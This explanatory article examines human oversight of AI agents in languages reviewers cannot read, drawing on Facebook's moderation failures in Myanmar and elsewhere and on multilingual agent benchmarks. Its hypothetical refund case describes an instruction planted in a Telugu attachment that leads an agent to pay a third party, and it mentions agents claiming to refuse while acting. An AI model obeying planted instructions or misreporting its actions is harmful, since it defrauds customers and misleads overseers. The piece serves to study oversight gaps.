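# Human oversight of AI systems in languages the overseers cannot read

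## What overseers of an AI system do, and where language enters

Human oversight of an AI system means that people, called overseers, are responsible for watching what the system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. The EU's AI Act requires this for high-risk systems. Many overseers now supervise AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as email, databases or a browser. These systems can write in more languages than any review team can read, so some overseers are responsible for conversations and actions they cannot follow in the original. Social media companies faced this problem earlier, when they moderated posts in languages few of their staff knew.

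Suppose an online retailer uses an AI customer service agent that can look up orders, open files that customers upload, and pay refunds. The retailer's review team reads only English. A customer in Hyderabad, India, types "mixer pani cheyatledu, refund kavali" ("the mixer doesn't work, I want a refund") and attaches a repairer's report in Telugu. The report includes a one-line instruction for any AI system that opens the file to pay the refund into the repairer's bank account. The agent sends the payment, which will clear in four hours, and tells the customer in Telugu that the money is on its way.

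The retailer has to get through five steps to stop the payment. First, something must flag the conversation among thousands of others. This is often done by a filter, an automatic classifier that scores single messages and blocks some or sends them to review. A filter on the customer's messages would find nothing, because the customer's request is honest. A rule that compares the name on the bank account with the name on the order would catch the payment in any language. A reviewer then reads the case, probably through machine translation, and judges whether anything is wrong. This is hard to judge because customers do sometimes want a refund to go straight to a repairer, and whether this customer did depends on one short Telugu sentence. A reviewer who is unsure, or who lacks the power to stop a payment, escalates the case to someone with more knowledge or authority, such as a colleague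 who reads Telugu or a manager in the finance department. Finally, someone acts by freezing the payment and perhaps cutting off the agent's access to the refund tool.

This is a finer division of the loop described in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), in which overseers monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and then monitor the effects. The paper treats monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer gathers cues until there is enough evidence to act. The cues therefore have to be available, and the overseer has to notice them and interpret them correctly. A language the overseer cannot read can interfere with each of these conditions. The line about the bank account may never reach the reviewer's screen, it may appear there as a block of Telugu script that the reviewer skips, or the translation may turn it into a routine remark about payment.

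### Four places where an unread language can appear

The reviewer opens the agent's trajectory, the full record of its run. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test of AI agents by government AI safety institutes, in which human annotators and AI models assessed whole trajectories. Each trajectory consisted of the task prompt, the agent's tool calls (with the reasoning before each call, what the agent sent to the tool and what came back) and the final output. Any of these can be in a language the reviewer does not know.

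The user's messages contain the request, so a reviewer who cannot read them cannot tell whether an action was authorised. Documents and tool results are a separate problem, because the user may not have read them either. In some of the tasks that Seah and colleagues used, the request was harmless but a file contained a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to a third party. An attachment can also be in Telugu when the rest of the conversation is in English, so a company that offers its service only in English may still have to oversee text its reviewers cannot read.

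The agent's reasoning trace is the text the model writes while it works towards an answer. In the refund case, a reviewer who can read the trace would naturally look there to find out why the agent changed the payee.

An agent's output includes its reply to the user and whatever it writes into emails, forms and databases. This output may not match the agent's actions. One of the faults that the institutes' annotators looked for was an agent carrying out a harmful task while stating that it had refused, which a reviewer who translated only the final reply would miss. The output also doesn't always stay in one language or script. Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gap*, asked four models to turn 142 English exchanges into Telugu in Latin letters. Gemini 2.5-flash included Telugu script in 24 of its responses, and Qwen3.5-35B returned the English unchanged in 16. GPT-5.5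 did neither, so the fault depends heavily on the model. When the script changes partway through a response, a filter or translation tool set up for one script receives text in another.

Some parts of a trajectory, such as amounts, dates and account numbers, are usually readable whatever the language. An overseer can tell from them that the agent paid 4,000 rupees to a certain account, but not whether the customer agreed to the payment.

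### Low-resource languages, mixed languages and scripts

Telugu is a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text and few labelled examples, however many people speak it. Labelled examples are texts that people have marked with the right answer, such as "threat" or "not a threat", which developers use to train and test filters. Telugu has over 85 million speakers, according to *A Breadth-First Catalog of Text Processing, Speech Processing and Multimodal Research* (2025). Yet W3Techs' *Usage of Telugu as content language broken down by operating systems* (2026) reports that it is used on less than 0.1% of the websites whose language W3Techs knows. The figure for English is 49.7% in another W3Techs survey (2026). A second report on joint testing, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), notes that Telugu was not listed as a supported language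 for any of the large models then available, though most could produce at least halting Telugu.

The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much training text it has. Bengali and English have broadly similar numbers of native speakers, but *Structural Silence* (2026) estimates that major training resources hold about 67 times as much English as Bengali. Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer*, compared Luxembourgish, which has around 400,000 speakers, with Oromo, Sindhi, Sundanese, Igbo and Yoruba. Each of these five languages has 50 to 100 times as many speakers as Luxembourgish but fewer Wikipedia articles and less text in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. They chose Luxembourgish partly because it is so unusual, so the comparison does not show that population has no effect. For African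 languages, *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025) found a weak correlation between the number of speakers and the number of research papers, and attributed the differences more to institutional support, available data and language policy. The number of papers is only a rough proxy for the amount of training text, but much of the work of making labelled examples happens in research projects of this kind.

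Counts of text can also overstate how much a language has. Philippy and colleagues checked several widely used collections of paired English and Luxembourgish sentences. In their sample from one collection, CCMatrix, 99% of the supposedly Luxembourgish sentences were in another language. A language can also have plenty of genuine text and still lack labels. Persian accounts for 0.70% of the pages in Common Crawl's July 2026 collection, slightly more than Arabic, and *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) argues that Persian is short of annotation rather than text. This matters for oversight because a model may converse well in a language for which nobody has the labelled examples needed to build or check a filter.

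The customer's message in the refund case is also hard because it mixes Telugu with the English words "mixer" and "refund" and is written in Latin letters. Code-switching, which is mixing two or more languages within one conversation or sentence, is ordinary in writing in much of South Asia. So is romanization, the use of Latin letters for a language that has its own script. Sharma and colleagues cite a collection of patients' WhatsApp messages in which 73% of the Telugu messages and 83% of the Hindi ones were romanized. Romanized Telugu has no standard spelling, so one person types "cheyatledu" and another "cheyatledhu". A filter that looks for particular words will miss the variants its developers did not think of.

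It is less clear how much romanization impairs current models. *Script Gap* (2025) tested models on sorting medical messages by urgency, and some lost 20 to 30 percentage points of accuracy in Kannada and Telugu when the text changed from native script to Latin letters. On a second set of messages, with identical content in both scripts, the average loss across five models was 5.4 points. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) compared the two scripts for questions that mixed English with Bengali, Hindi, Marathi or Urdu, and found no clear pattern in which script the models understood better. These results may be compatible, because that comparison did not include Telugu or Kannada, where the large losses appeared. An operator therefore cannot assume that a result for Hindi will hold for Telugu.

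Dialects add variation that is harder to see. Telugu speakers in Telangana use more Urdu vocabulary than speakers on the coast of Andhra Pradesh, and a filter or reviewer trained on the written standard may misinterpret dialect. An operator's list of supported languages will show "Telugu" whether or not this happens.

### Recall, false positives and the chain formula

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a filter catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Neither number alone is much use for judging how well a filter works. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark in 30 languages, tests whether models can tell if a sentence contains a grammatical error, and half of its sentences do. A model that always answered "yes" would have a recall of 100%, but also a false-positive rate of 100%.

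The false-positive rate matters to overseers because it affects how much time they spend on harmless conversations. Suppose 100 conversations in 10,000 are harmful (these numbers are invented). A filter with a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 sends reviewers 80 harmful conversations and 495 harmless ones, so about one in seven is harmful. If recall falls to 0.5 and the false-positive rate rises to 0.15 in a language the filter handles badly, reviewers get 50 harmful conversations and 1,485 harmless ones. They have more than two and a half times as many conversations to read, only about one in thirty is harmful, and half of the harmful conversations never reach them.

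Recall is also the first factor in the chance that oversight as a whole succeeds. For a harmful act to be stopped in time, every step has to work, and each step can only work on the cases that survived the one before:

$$P(\text{stopped}) = P(\text{flagged}) \times P(\text{understood} \mid \text{flagged}) \times P(\text{judged correctly} \mid \text{understood}) \times P(\text{escalated in time} \mid \text{judged correctly})$$

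The vertical bar means "given that". The table follows 1,000 harmful acts through the chain in two languages. All of the probabilities are invented.

| Step | Well-served language: chance of success | Acts still on course to be stopped | Poorly served language: chance of success | Acts still on course to be stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging | 0.8 | 800 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Reading | 0.9 | 720 | 0.7 | 350 |
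| Judging | 0.9 | 648 | 0.7 | 245 |
| Escalating in time | 0.9 | 583 | 0.6 | 147 |

The chance of stopping a harmful act is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.58 in the well-served language and 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.15 in the poorly served one, about a quarter as high. No single step in the poorly served language looks disastrous, and reviewers who understand seven cases in ten might think they are coping, but the losses multiply. It is hard to make up the difference by fixing one step. A perfect filter would raise 0.15 only to 0.29, half the figure for the well-served language.

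The formula leaves out the fifth step, so it assumes that the action works once a case reaches the right person in time. It also leaves out lucky outcomes, such as when a reviewer who cannot follow the case freezes the payment anyway. Replacing the invented numbers with measured ones would require measuring each step on the cases that reach it. If the filter misses most romanized messages, the reviewers see mainly Telugu in its own script, and their success rate on those cases is weak evidence of how they would do with the messages that never reached them.

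Safety engineers have long reasoned this way about people who operate dangerous machinery. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus, 2020) sets out a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission method that divides an operator's task into detection, understanding, decision-making, action, and coordination between teams. The task fails if any function it requires fails. The method treats time separately. If $P_c$ is the chance of an error in those functions and $P_t$ the chance that time runs out, the overall chance of failure is $1 - (1 - P_c)(1 - P_t)$. The chain formula includes time in its last factor, which is reasonable as long as most of the delay comes from finding someone who can read the case. If translation and reading are also slow, time should have its own term.

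### What an overseer needs

Researchers have tried to define what an overseer needs to be effective, though most of this work is not concerned with language. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer needs the power to change what the system does or what follows from it, enough knowledge of the situation to see a risk and know what would reduce it, enough self-control to choose an action and carry it through, and the intention to reduce risk. The argument is conceptual, and Sterz and colleagues did not test it on working overseers. In the refund case, even a reviewer who had the authority to freeze payments and intended to protect the customer would lack the knowledge that this payment is the one to freeze. Sterz and colleagues add that the necessary knowledge sometimes includes social and cultural matters, which a literal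 translation may not convey.

Overseers can lack time or authority even when their understanding is adequate. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, list time, resources and clear roles among the things that effective oversight depends on. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the formal power to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The EDPS concluded that the advisers could not intervene meaningfully, and none of the reasons it gives involves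 a foreign language. A reviewer who has to work from translations faces the same constraints and has less time for each case.

Organisations often respond to doubts about oversight by adding reviewers. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) explains why this helps only with some failures. Further review can reduce the errors reviewers make because they are fallible, but not the ones they make because they lack the understanding to recognise a type of failure. A second English-only reviewer might catch the refund if the first was tired or hurried, but if the translation has dropped the line about the bank account, both will let the payment through.

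## Content moderation in languages that platforms did not staff

Social media companies have been doing something like the retailer's job, on a far larger scale, for well over a decade. Filters and users flag posts that may break a platform's rules, and reviewers decide whether to remove them, passing hard cases to someone more senior. Many of these posts are in languages that few or none of the reviewers know. Because the posts are public, journalists, activists and UN investigators have been able to check the results from outside. Facebook's parent company (called Meta since 2021) has also paid for several reviews of its own conduct. No other large oversight operation has left such a long record of what happens when reviewers don't know the language, though most of that record concerns one company and countries where something went badly wrong.

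### Myanmar, 2014 to 2018

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and about 700,000 people fled the country. Calls for violence against them had been appearing on Facebook for years. Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) describes more than 1,000 posts, comments, images and videos attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims that were still on the site a year after the campaign began. Almost all were in Burmese, and some were six years old. Facebook had failed to apply its existing rules against such material. When Reuters showed it some of the posts, the company removed them and accepted that they all broke those rules.

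In September 2018, the United Nations fact-finding mission on Myanmar described the role of social media as significant, but it also wanted an independent examination of how far posts had led to violence.

Facebook did not publish how many of its reviewers could read Burmese. Most of the figures below come from Reuters, which relied on former employees, other people familiar with the work, and messages that Facebook staff sent in a private Facebook group shared with Myanmar activists and researchers. The last figure comes from *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018), the company's response to a review it had commissioned from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a non-profit consultancy.

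| When | People reviewing Burmese posts | Where they worked |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 Burmese speaker | Dublin |
| 2015 | about 4 Burmese speakers | Dublin and Manila |
| April 2018 | 3 full-time Burmese speakers, plus contractors | Dublin; contractors in Kuala Lumpur |
| June 2018 | about 60 contractors assigned to Myanmar | Kuala Lumpur |
| November 2018 | 99 native speakers | not stated |

In 2015 Facebook had 7.3 million active users in Myanmar, or about 1.8 million for each reviewer who could read their posts. By November 2018 there were about 180,000 users per reviewer, assuming Myanmar still had the 18 million users that Reuters reported in August. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) cites an investigation that counted only five Burmese speakers in April 2018. This is hard to reconcile with a team of 60 in June, unless most of the team was new or some members did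 not read Burmese. A Facebook official told Reuters that the worldwide number of Burmese-speaking reviewers was "impossible to know", and without such a number a company cannot work out whether it has enough reviewers for a language.

The people spreading hatred had far more staff. Amnesty International cites an estimate that the army and Ma Ba Tha, a Buddhist nationalist movement, together employed hundreds of people full time to spread their messages on Facebook.

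Flagging was the first step to fail, and Rio's *The Role of Social Media in Fomenting Violence* describes Facebook's capacity to detect harmful posts in Burmese automatically as minimal. One reason was that Burmese text was encoded in two incompatible ways. Computers store text as numbers, and the international standard Unicode fixes which number stands for which character. Most people in Myanmar used a different system, Zawgyi, which assigns many of the same numbers to different Burmese characters. The same sentence could therefore reach Facebook as two different strings of numbers, depending on the phone, and a filter built for one would get nonsense from the other. Warofka wrote that this made automatic detection and user reporting harder and reduced support for Myanmar's other languages. Variant spellings in romanized Telugu have a similar effect, except that a human reader with the right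 font would see nothing unusual in the Burmese text.

Facebook therefore relied heavily on users to report posts. At first the reporting form was in English, which most people in Myanmar don't speak. Even people who did could have trouble using it. Activists reported a photograph of an aid worker, posted with a comment calling him a traitor to the nation. Facebook replied that the photograph broke no rules. After six weeks of complaints, an employee explained that the report had failed because it concerned the photograph and not the comment above it. This fault in the form could have caused the same failure with an English post, although a reviewer who could read the comment might have noticed the problem anyway.

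Facebook's detection of hate speech in Myanmar improved. Warofka reported that in the third quarter of 2018 the company acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech there and found 63% of them before any user reported them, up from 13% in the last quarter of 2017. This "proactive rate" is a share of what the company removed. It differs from recall, which is a share of everything the company should have removed. Suppose users write 1,000 hateful posts in a month, and the company removes 63 because of the filter and another 37 because of user reports. The proactive rate is 63%, but the filter's recall is only 6.3%, and 900 of the posts are still up. The proactive rate would even rise if the reporting form got worse, because user reports would then lead to fewer removals. The increase from 13% to 63% is good evidence that the filter was doing more than before, but it does not show how much hate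 speech the filter was missing.

Reports then had to reach someone who could read them. Facebook outsourced much of its Asian moderation to the consultancy Accenture, whose team in Manila had no Burmese speakers until 2015. The people there who reviewed posts from Myanmar spoke English. One of them told Reuters that when they couldn't understand possible hate speech, they would reply "I don't know the language", and Facebook would have to solve it. Reviewers were meant to escalate such cases, but in 2014 Facebook had only the one Burmese-speaking contractor in Dublin to receive them. Facebook's machine translation tool was no substitute, as it turned a call to kill Muslims into a sentence about a rainbow. When Myanmar's government began reporting posts by email, a consultant who had arranged the contact found that officials had to translate the posts into English first.

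Reviewers who did know the language had little time to judge each item. Former moderators of Southeast Asian content told Reuters that they often handled 1,000 or more items a day, sometimes with only a few seconds for each. A thousand items in an eight-hour day leaves an average of 29 seconds each. The moderators also said they were trained to leave a post up when in doubt. Facebook replied that it set no quota and encouraged reviewers to take the time they needed.

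The Intercept's *Facebook Brushed Off the U.N. Five Separate Times Over Calls for Murder* (2018) quotes the UN mission's account of a post that called a human rights defender a traitor for supposedly cooperating with the mission. Users shared the post more than 1,000 times, and several comments called for the person to be killed. The mission reported it four times, and each time Facebook answered that it broke none of its specific rules. An email to an official Facebook address got no reply. Facebook removed the post several weeks later, after the mission went through a personal contact at the company, but months afterwards the mission found at least 16 copies still circulating. Flagging worked, since Facebook received four reports. The failure was in reading or judging the post, but the standard replies don't reveal which, because they don't show whether anyone who knew Burmese had looked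 at it.

People often reported problems to Facebook through personal contacts. Activists used the private Facebook group to alert company staff, and the technology hub Phandeeyar raised problems with the company dozens of times. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, said in an interview that the company's systems had caught a wave of inflammatory messages the previous September. Phandeeyar and five other Myanmar groups replied, "We believe your system, in this case, was us." Zuckerberg apologised. In its detailed findings, reprinted in Sri Lanka Brief's *OHCHR Myanmar report*, the UN mission recommended a formal early warning system for emergencies that civil society would help run, and enough moderators who knew both the language and the country. Facebook was already adding moderators, but they could only help with posts that a person or system had flagged.

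### Ethiopia and other countries with few reviewers

The same gaps appeared in Ethiopia, where war broke out in the Tigray region in November 2020. The Facebook Papers, internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021, showed that in 2020 Facebook had no hate speech filter for Amharic or Oromo, the country's two most widely spoken languages. By November 2021 the company reported that it had automatic detection in both, and reviewers for Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. It did not list automatic detection for Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray, so a reviewer would usually have seen a Tigrinya post only if a user had reported it, roughly as had been the case for Burmese.

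In Sri Lanka, anti-Muslim posts in Sinhala spread on Facebook before and during riots in 2018. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, by APC, a network of digital rights groups, cites a review that Meta commissioned from the consultancy Article One. The review found that Facebook had "only two resource persons" to review content in Sinhala. Local groups had complained that the company ignored most of their reports, as would be expected with so few reviewers.

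Campaigners have also tested the platforms by submitting advertisements that call for violence. These tests are useful because platforms review advertisements before they appear, so the results don't depend on anyone reporting them. In India in 2024, Meta approved 14 of 22 such advertisements in Hindi, Gujarati, Kannada, Bengali and English, and three more after small changes, according to APC. Olofsson (2025), in *When AI Can’t Understand Your Language, Democracy Breaks Down*, describes a similar test before Kenya's 2022 elections, in which Facebook approved advertisements with explicit hate speech in Swahili and English. Olofsson presents this as a probable example of safety systems failing in poorly supported languages, but the approval of the English advertisements counts against that reading, since better Swahili filters would not have stopped them. The Indian total is not broken down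 by language, so it can't show whether Meta's review worked better in English than in the other languages.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, published reports in 2024 and 2025 on moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili (Swahili), Tamil and Quechua. The reports draw largely on interviews with users and people who had worked in moderation. In the Maghrebi study, moderators said they had to review posts in Arabic dialects from other regions that they did not understand well. Users of Maghrebi Arabic and Tamil said they altered their spelling to get legitimate political posts past the filters. Kiswahili speakers worried more about hate speech and misinformation that stayed up. Quechua, which millions of people speak in the Andes, had hardly any moderation by people who knew it. Such interviews can explain how errors arise, but they can't provide an error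 rate for each language.

### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

The clearest case of missed harm and wrongful removal occurring together comes from the May 2021 fighting between Israel and Hamas. Palestinian users complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing legitimate posts about it. In September 2021 the Oversight Board, a body that Meta created and funds to review its moderation decisions, recommended an independent examination of whether the company had moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. According to Meta (2025), planning for such a review began before the Board's recommendation.

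Meta again chose BSR, which worked from September 2021 to April 2022. BSR interviewed Meta staff and people affected, and analysed cases in both languages from Israel or Palestine, including decisions by human reviewers and by automated systems. Although Meta paid for the work, BSR's access to the company's own cases makes it stronger evidence than tests from outside.

BSR found that Meta had a filter for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, according to the Free Speech Project's *Report finds Facebook censored Free Speech rights of Palestinian users*. This difference alone can produce unequal treatment, even if every reviewer is fair. Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that there are 10,000 posts in each language and 100 of them break the rules. The Arabic filter performs like the better one in the earlier example, so it sends reviewers 80 posts that break the rules and 495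 that do not. In Hebrew, reviewers see only what users report, which is 30 posts that break the rules and 20 that do not. If reviewers in both languages wrongly remove one in ten of the harmless posts they see, Arabic speakers lose about 50 legitimate posts and Hebrew speakers lose 2. Reviewers also never see 70 of the Hebrew posts that break the rules, compared with 20 of the Arabic ones. An audit of the reviewers' accuracy alone would find no difference between the languages.

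Besides the filter, BSR cited Meta's rules on terrorist organisations as a cause, because they make people who post in Arabic more likely to have their posts flagged or blocked. For example, a worker at an outsourcing company put the hashtag #AlAqsa on a list of blocked hashtags because the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade was on Meta's list of terrorist organisations. Al-Aqsa is also the name of one of the holiest mosques in Islam, and clashes there were major news that month. The worker had read the word correctly but misjudged it, and the block automatically removed the hashtag from search results for everyone who used it.

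The Intercept (2022) quotes BSR's finding that Arabic posts "may not have been routed" to reviewers who understood the dialect, though BSR's wording does not specify how often posts went to the wrong reviewer. Spoken Arabic varies so much that a Moroccan reviewer can struggle with a post from Gaza, and a system that records both dialects only as "Arabic" cannot use dialect to match posts to reviewers. Meta was also short of Arabic and Hebrew speakers when the number of posts surged.

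Each mistaken removal could add a strike to the user's account, and strikes reduced how widely Meta showed that person's later posts. A user could therefore lose much of their audience because of a few errors, without being able to see why.

BSR found no intentional bias, but it found several instances of unintentional bias that arose from Meta's policies and practices together with outside events. It made 21 recommendations. Lawfare reports that Meta agreed to carry out ten of them and part of four more, was still assessing six, and declined one. Meta (2022) said it had launched a Hebrew hostile speech filter since the fighting, so it had dealt with the missing filter before BSR published its findings. Meta was still assessing the recommendation to route Arabic posts by dialect. Building a Hebrew filter is a single engineering project, but routing posts by dialect requires a company to identify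 the dialect of a short post, know which dialects each reviewer understands, and have reviewers available for every dialect when a crisis starts.

### Testing Facebook's reporting system in Myanmar again

The years after 2018 should be a good test of whether investment in one language lasts, and Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) provides an outside check. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the group collected 232 Facebook posts that it judged serious enough to justify restriction under international human rights law. It waited a month to see whether each post would disappear, then used ordinary accounts inside Myanmar to report those that remained, and appealed whenever Facebook rejected a report.

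After a month, 132 of the posts (57%) were gone. Facebook accepted only 3 of the 100 reports about the rest. After appeals, it removed or restricted another 13, which left 84 posts (36% of the sample) still up. More than half of the posts in the sample targeted the Rohingya. Very few posts called openly for violence, partly because the group reported the most dangerous ones immediately and kept them out of the sample. Most used slurs and mockery, or accused a whole people of being criminals or terrorists, and these are harder for a filter to recognise than an explicit threat.

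The first figure is much better than anything from 2015 would suggest, but it may overstate Facebook's performance. When a post disappears, outsiders cannot tell whether a filter removed it, another user reported it, or its author deleted it. The group also chose its posts through keyword searches, platform recommendations and referrals from other organisations, so the percentages do not describe all hate speech in Myanmar.

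Facebook rejected most of the reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after submission, and most of the appeals after exactly 156 hours, while the reports it accepted followed no such pattern. Human Rights Myanmar suggests that the system may close reports automatically at a deadline, but notes that batch processing could produce the same pattern. If the system did close them automatically, no person, and perhaps no AI system, read these reports, even though their senders received what looked like a decision.

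Language is only one possible explanation for these results. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would do less proactive enforcement everywhere and focus its automated systems on illegal material and the most serious violations. According to Meta figures reported by Human Rights Myanmar, worldwide removals for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million in the second half of 2024 to 2.5 million in the second half of 2025. Some of the posts that stayed up in Myanmar might also have stayed up if they had been in English. Separating the two causes would require Meta's results for each country or language, but Meta publishes only global totals. The UN mission had already complained in 2018 about the lack of country data. EU law requires large platforms to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language, but this requirement does not cover Burmese.

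### Language models take over the review

Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI systems would take over much of its content review during the next few years, leaving less work for outside contractors. Many languages had no filter because the older filters needed labelled examples. A large language model learns from text in many languages, so a company can give it written rules to apply to posts in any language it has some grasp of. Meta said that the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before.

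This could be a real improvement. In a language with no filter and two reviewers, even a mediocre model would catch harmful posts that now go unread, and the platform would not need weeks to recruit more readers in a crisis. The Oversight Board, which has often criticised Meta, welcomed the plan and listed better moderation in low-resource languages among its potential benefits.

The 98% figure measures only coverage, and a model can process a language without understanding it well, as the halting Telugu of recent models shows. The figure is also ambiguous, because a Quechua speaker who also speaks Spanish may count as covered through Spanish even if the system understands no Quechua. Even on a generous reading, the remaining 2% of roughly six billion internet users is about 120 million people.

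According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares these systems' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys a system only once it has consistently done better than current methods. Meta reports results by type of violation, and neither of its two pages breaks any result down by language. One system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught before. Another found more than twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. A third reduced user reports about impersonators of the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%.

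The test is also weaker in languages with few reviewers. Beating current methods is a demanding standard in English, where the system can be compared with many experienced reviewers. Where the company has hardly any reviewers, there may be no experienced ones to provide the right answers, and a system can beat current methods while still missing most of the harmful content.

In June, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, citing the Financial Times, that AI tools already handled half of Meta's content review tasks and that the company aimed for 90% by the end of the year. APC adds that Meta had cut 8,000 jobs in May, including some in teams that deal with disinformation, hate speech and harassment.

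*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises what Meta employees told the Guardian in November, when they called the company's content moderation "a mess". They said the AI systems have trouble with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often remove posts that should stay up. They also said that some teams had lost half their staff, and that employees trying to correct an error sometimes found that the team responsible no longer existed. The accounts are anonymous, include no figures on errors, and come from people whose colleagues had lost their jobs. Still, these employees see errors that outsiders can't, and their complaint about disbanded teams concerns escalation, which a test of the model's accuracy would not measure.

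Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and found 10% more actual violations. Both claims could be true at once with those of the employees, because an average can improve while some languages get worse. Suppose that human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 95 of them in well-served languages and 5 in poorly served ones (again, the numbers are invented). If the AI system makes 15% fewer mistakes in the first group and 25% more in the second, the total is

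$$95 \times 0.85 + 5 \times 1.25 = 80.75 + 6.25 = 87$$

which is 13% fewer mistakes than before. People who write in the poorly served languages would see their posts handled noticeably worse, and the published average would not show it. The opposite is also possible. The biggest gains could be in languages where reviewers were scarcest, in which case Meta would have a good reason to publish the breakdown.

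Outside counts don't settle this either. bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times the 2025 rate. But a monitoring group's count can rise because more people have heard of it, and these figures are not split by language.

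In October, the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) opened an inquiry into the use of language models for moderation. The Board asked for evidence on low-resource languages, on how to route posts and escalate them to human reviewers, and on how to test and audit the systems. It has confidential early access to Meta's new system, so it is better placed than any outside researcher to find out whether the average hides large differences between languages, if Meta has measured them and lets the Board publish the answer.

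### What carries over to AI agents

Companies that oversee AI agents are likely to repeat several of these failures. A retailer can list "Telugu" as a supported language, as Meta recorded "Arabic", without knowing whether its reviewers understand the dialect its customers use. It can close unread cases at a deadline to keep the queue short, and report a good average across all its customers, most of whom write in English. A filter that misunderstands Telugu may let the payment to the repairer through and also freeze legitimate refunds, making Telugu-speaking customers wait longer for their money than English-speaking ones.

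The largest difference between posts and an agent's conversations is that posts have an audience. In Myanmar, people outside Facebook who could read the posts reported them and kept complaining when the company did nothing. Reuters and the UN mission could collect examples, and Human Rights Myanmar could use a few ordinary accounts to measure how Facebook handled its reports. By contrast, usually only the user and the company running an agent can see its conversation, and the user sees only part of it. The customer in Hyderabad can read the agent's message that the money is on its way, but not the tool call that sends it to the repairer's account. Outside researchers can give an agent test tasks in Telugu and see what it does, but they cannot count the real cases that the company's reviewers miss.

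Operators of agents also have some advantages that Facebook lacked. An operator can hold a payment until someone approves it, while most posts are public before anyone reviews them. A simple rule, such as checking that the names on the order and the bank account match, can catch some of an agent's harmful actions, whereas hate speech is harmful because of what the words mean. Facebook could hardly stop people from writing in Burmese once they had joined, but a retailer can let its agent answer questions in Telugu and have a person handle refunds until it has reviewers who read the language.

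These advantages help only if the company uses them before something goes wrong, because it will hear about its mistakes later than Facebook did. If a reviewer misses the line about the bank account, the first outsider to notice will probably be the customer, days later, when the refund fails to arrive.

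## How AI agents behave outside English

An overseer who can't read Telugu can still watch an agent's tool calls for unusual behaviour. This works only if the overseer knows how the agent normally behaves in Telugu, but most of what developers know about normal behaviour comes from tests in English. In 2026 several research groups gave agents the same tasks in English and in other languages and compared the results.

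### The same tasks in eleven languages

In *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, one of the most detailed comparisons, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues at Meta (2026) machine-translated an English test of agents into French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Mandarin, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. Each task takes place on a simulated phone that holds an invented person's emails, contacts and calendar. The agent might have to save 13 apartments and email their average price to a broker. An automatic checker compares every action that changed something on the phone with a list of required actions, and an AI judge checks the wording of messages and answers.

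The table gives the share of tasks that each agent solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Agent | English | Average of the ten other languages | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7% | 73.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 58.5% | 9.9 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5% | 54.2% | 12.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3% | 51.4% | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 53.4% | 8.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 62.2% | 50.2% | 12.0 |
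| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 56.6% | 38.2% | 18.4 |

Every agent did worse outside English, with the largest losses in Mandarin, Japanese and Hindi. The losses also varied by type of task, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less than 3 points on tasks that required adapting to changes along the way. The test covers only one Indian language and no African ones, and Caciolai and colleagues expect wider gaps in languages with fewer resources.

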